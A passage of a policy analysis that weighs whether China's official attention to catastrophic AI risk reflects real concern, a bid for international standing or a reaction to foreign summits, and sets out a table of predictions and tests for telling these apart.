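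Accounts from former American officials fit the second explanation. One told ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing first resisted talks on AI safety, then accepted them after realising that the world wanted the two powers to lead and that there was little downside. In Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), Melanie Hart of the Atlantic Council said China used the talks mainly to gather information about the United States and often sent diplomats without technical expertise. Both accounts concern talks under President Biden, before most of the steps described here.

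The third explanation is that China was responding to foreign summits. Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA to the Bletchley summit, where Chinese experts saw Britain and the United States announce their institutes. They say the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. But they also describe its leading experts as genuinely concerned, and say Chinese scientists' worries date back to the late 2010s. Each of the three explanations could therefore be true of different people in the same organisation. The AI Frontiers article has the same authors and draws on the same research, so it doesn't count as separate support.

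The timing is some evidence that China was not simply imitating other countries. By early 2025, foreign interest in catastrophic risk was fading, and France and India had just announced institutes without discussing whether AI might become hard to control. CnAISDA nevertheless made catastrophic risk central, and Chinese official language about loss of control became more explicit over the next 18 months. That pattern fits either real concern or a bid for standing, since a government that wants to lead has more to gain when others withdraw.

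The three explanations predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Real concern | Costly steps at home, including some that foreigners never hear about | Years of warnings without a binding duty or published tests |
| International standing | More warnings in texts for foreigners, and cheap, visible steps | Equally strong warnings in internal documents, or restrictions that hurt Chinese companies |
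| Foreign summits | New wording and bodies soon after each summit, then a decline | Continued growth after the summits turn to other subjects |

An analyst could separate the first two by comparing texts on the same subject for domestic and foreign readers, then looking at budgets and any releases that regulators had delayed. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a demanding test because they are central to China's AI strategy. A safety rule restricting them would be expensive for Chinese companies and hard to explain as publicity. Concordia AI reported new Chinese controls on AI exports in October 2026 but said they did not mean the end of open-weight releases.

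Real concern might even reduce the amount of language available to measure. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could persuade Beijing to restrict open-weight models, but China's handling of COVID-19 suggests to her that it would do so without sharing what had happened. Officials would then be more worried about frontier risk but write less about it for foreign readers.
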